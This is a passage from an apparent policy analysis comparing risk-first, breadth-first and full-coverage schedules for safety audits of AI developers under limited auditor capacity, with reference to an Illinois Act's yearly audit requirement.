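The risk-first plan therefore makes sense when two developers clearly have more dangerous models than the rest, and when a failure, such as stolen weights, could not be undone. It is also safer if the number of auditors might not grow. If capacity stayed at 100 weeks a year, the first adversarial test under the breadth-first plan would not start until about May of year three. Under the risk-first plan, testers would attack A's and B's security in year one whether or not capacity grew. However, auditors who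 fear lawsuits may be least willing to work for those two developers.

The breadth-first plan is better when the developers have similar models, or when the regulator knows too little to rank them. Its first year would also produce much of the information needed to rank them. Under the risk-first plan, C, D and E would know that no auditor was coming in the first year, so they could neglect their security throughout it without an auditor finding out. The breadth-first plan would give no developer such a year.

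### A full audit of every developer every year

A law could instead require all nine tests at every developer every year. In the example, that would take 480 auditor-weeks a year, or 1,920 over four years, but auditors can supply only 740 in that time. In year one they could complete a full audit of one developer, and the other four would break the law even if they tried to comply. Alternatively, auditors could spend 20 weeks on each developer, which is enough for three design tests. This would match the first year of the breadth-first plan, except that the public would think each developer had passed a full audit.

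Defenders of such a law could reply that supply depends on demand. The shortfall in year one is 380 weeks, or about ten full-time auditors, and firms might well hire and train that many if a statute guaranteed them work. Without that guarantee, capacity might never reach 240 weeks. But the new auditors would need the right mix of skills and no disqualifying ties to the developers, and a firm in a hurry might hire people who met neither condition. Brundage and colleagues favour using demand to grow the field, but warn that impossible requirements encourage auditors to cut corners.

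A legislature could get part of both benefits by requiring an annual audit of every developer and increasing the minimum depth of the audits over time. It might require design tests from the first year, operating tests on a sample of areas from the second, and adversarial tests from the third, with a public review of auditor numbers before each step.

The Illinois Act is closer to this than to a law that demands every test, because it requires a yearly audit of all of Section 10 but sets no minimum depth. The breadth-first plan could probably satisfy the Act, but the risk-first plan could not, because an auditor who had never looked at C's weight security could not honestly report that C had substantially complied. Once Illinois auditors had covered all of Section 10, they could still put the riskiest developers first. In year two of the example, repeating all the design tests would take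 90 of the 160 weeks, leaving 70 weeks, which is enough for the 52 weeks of operating and adversarial tests of security at A and B.
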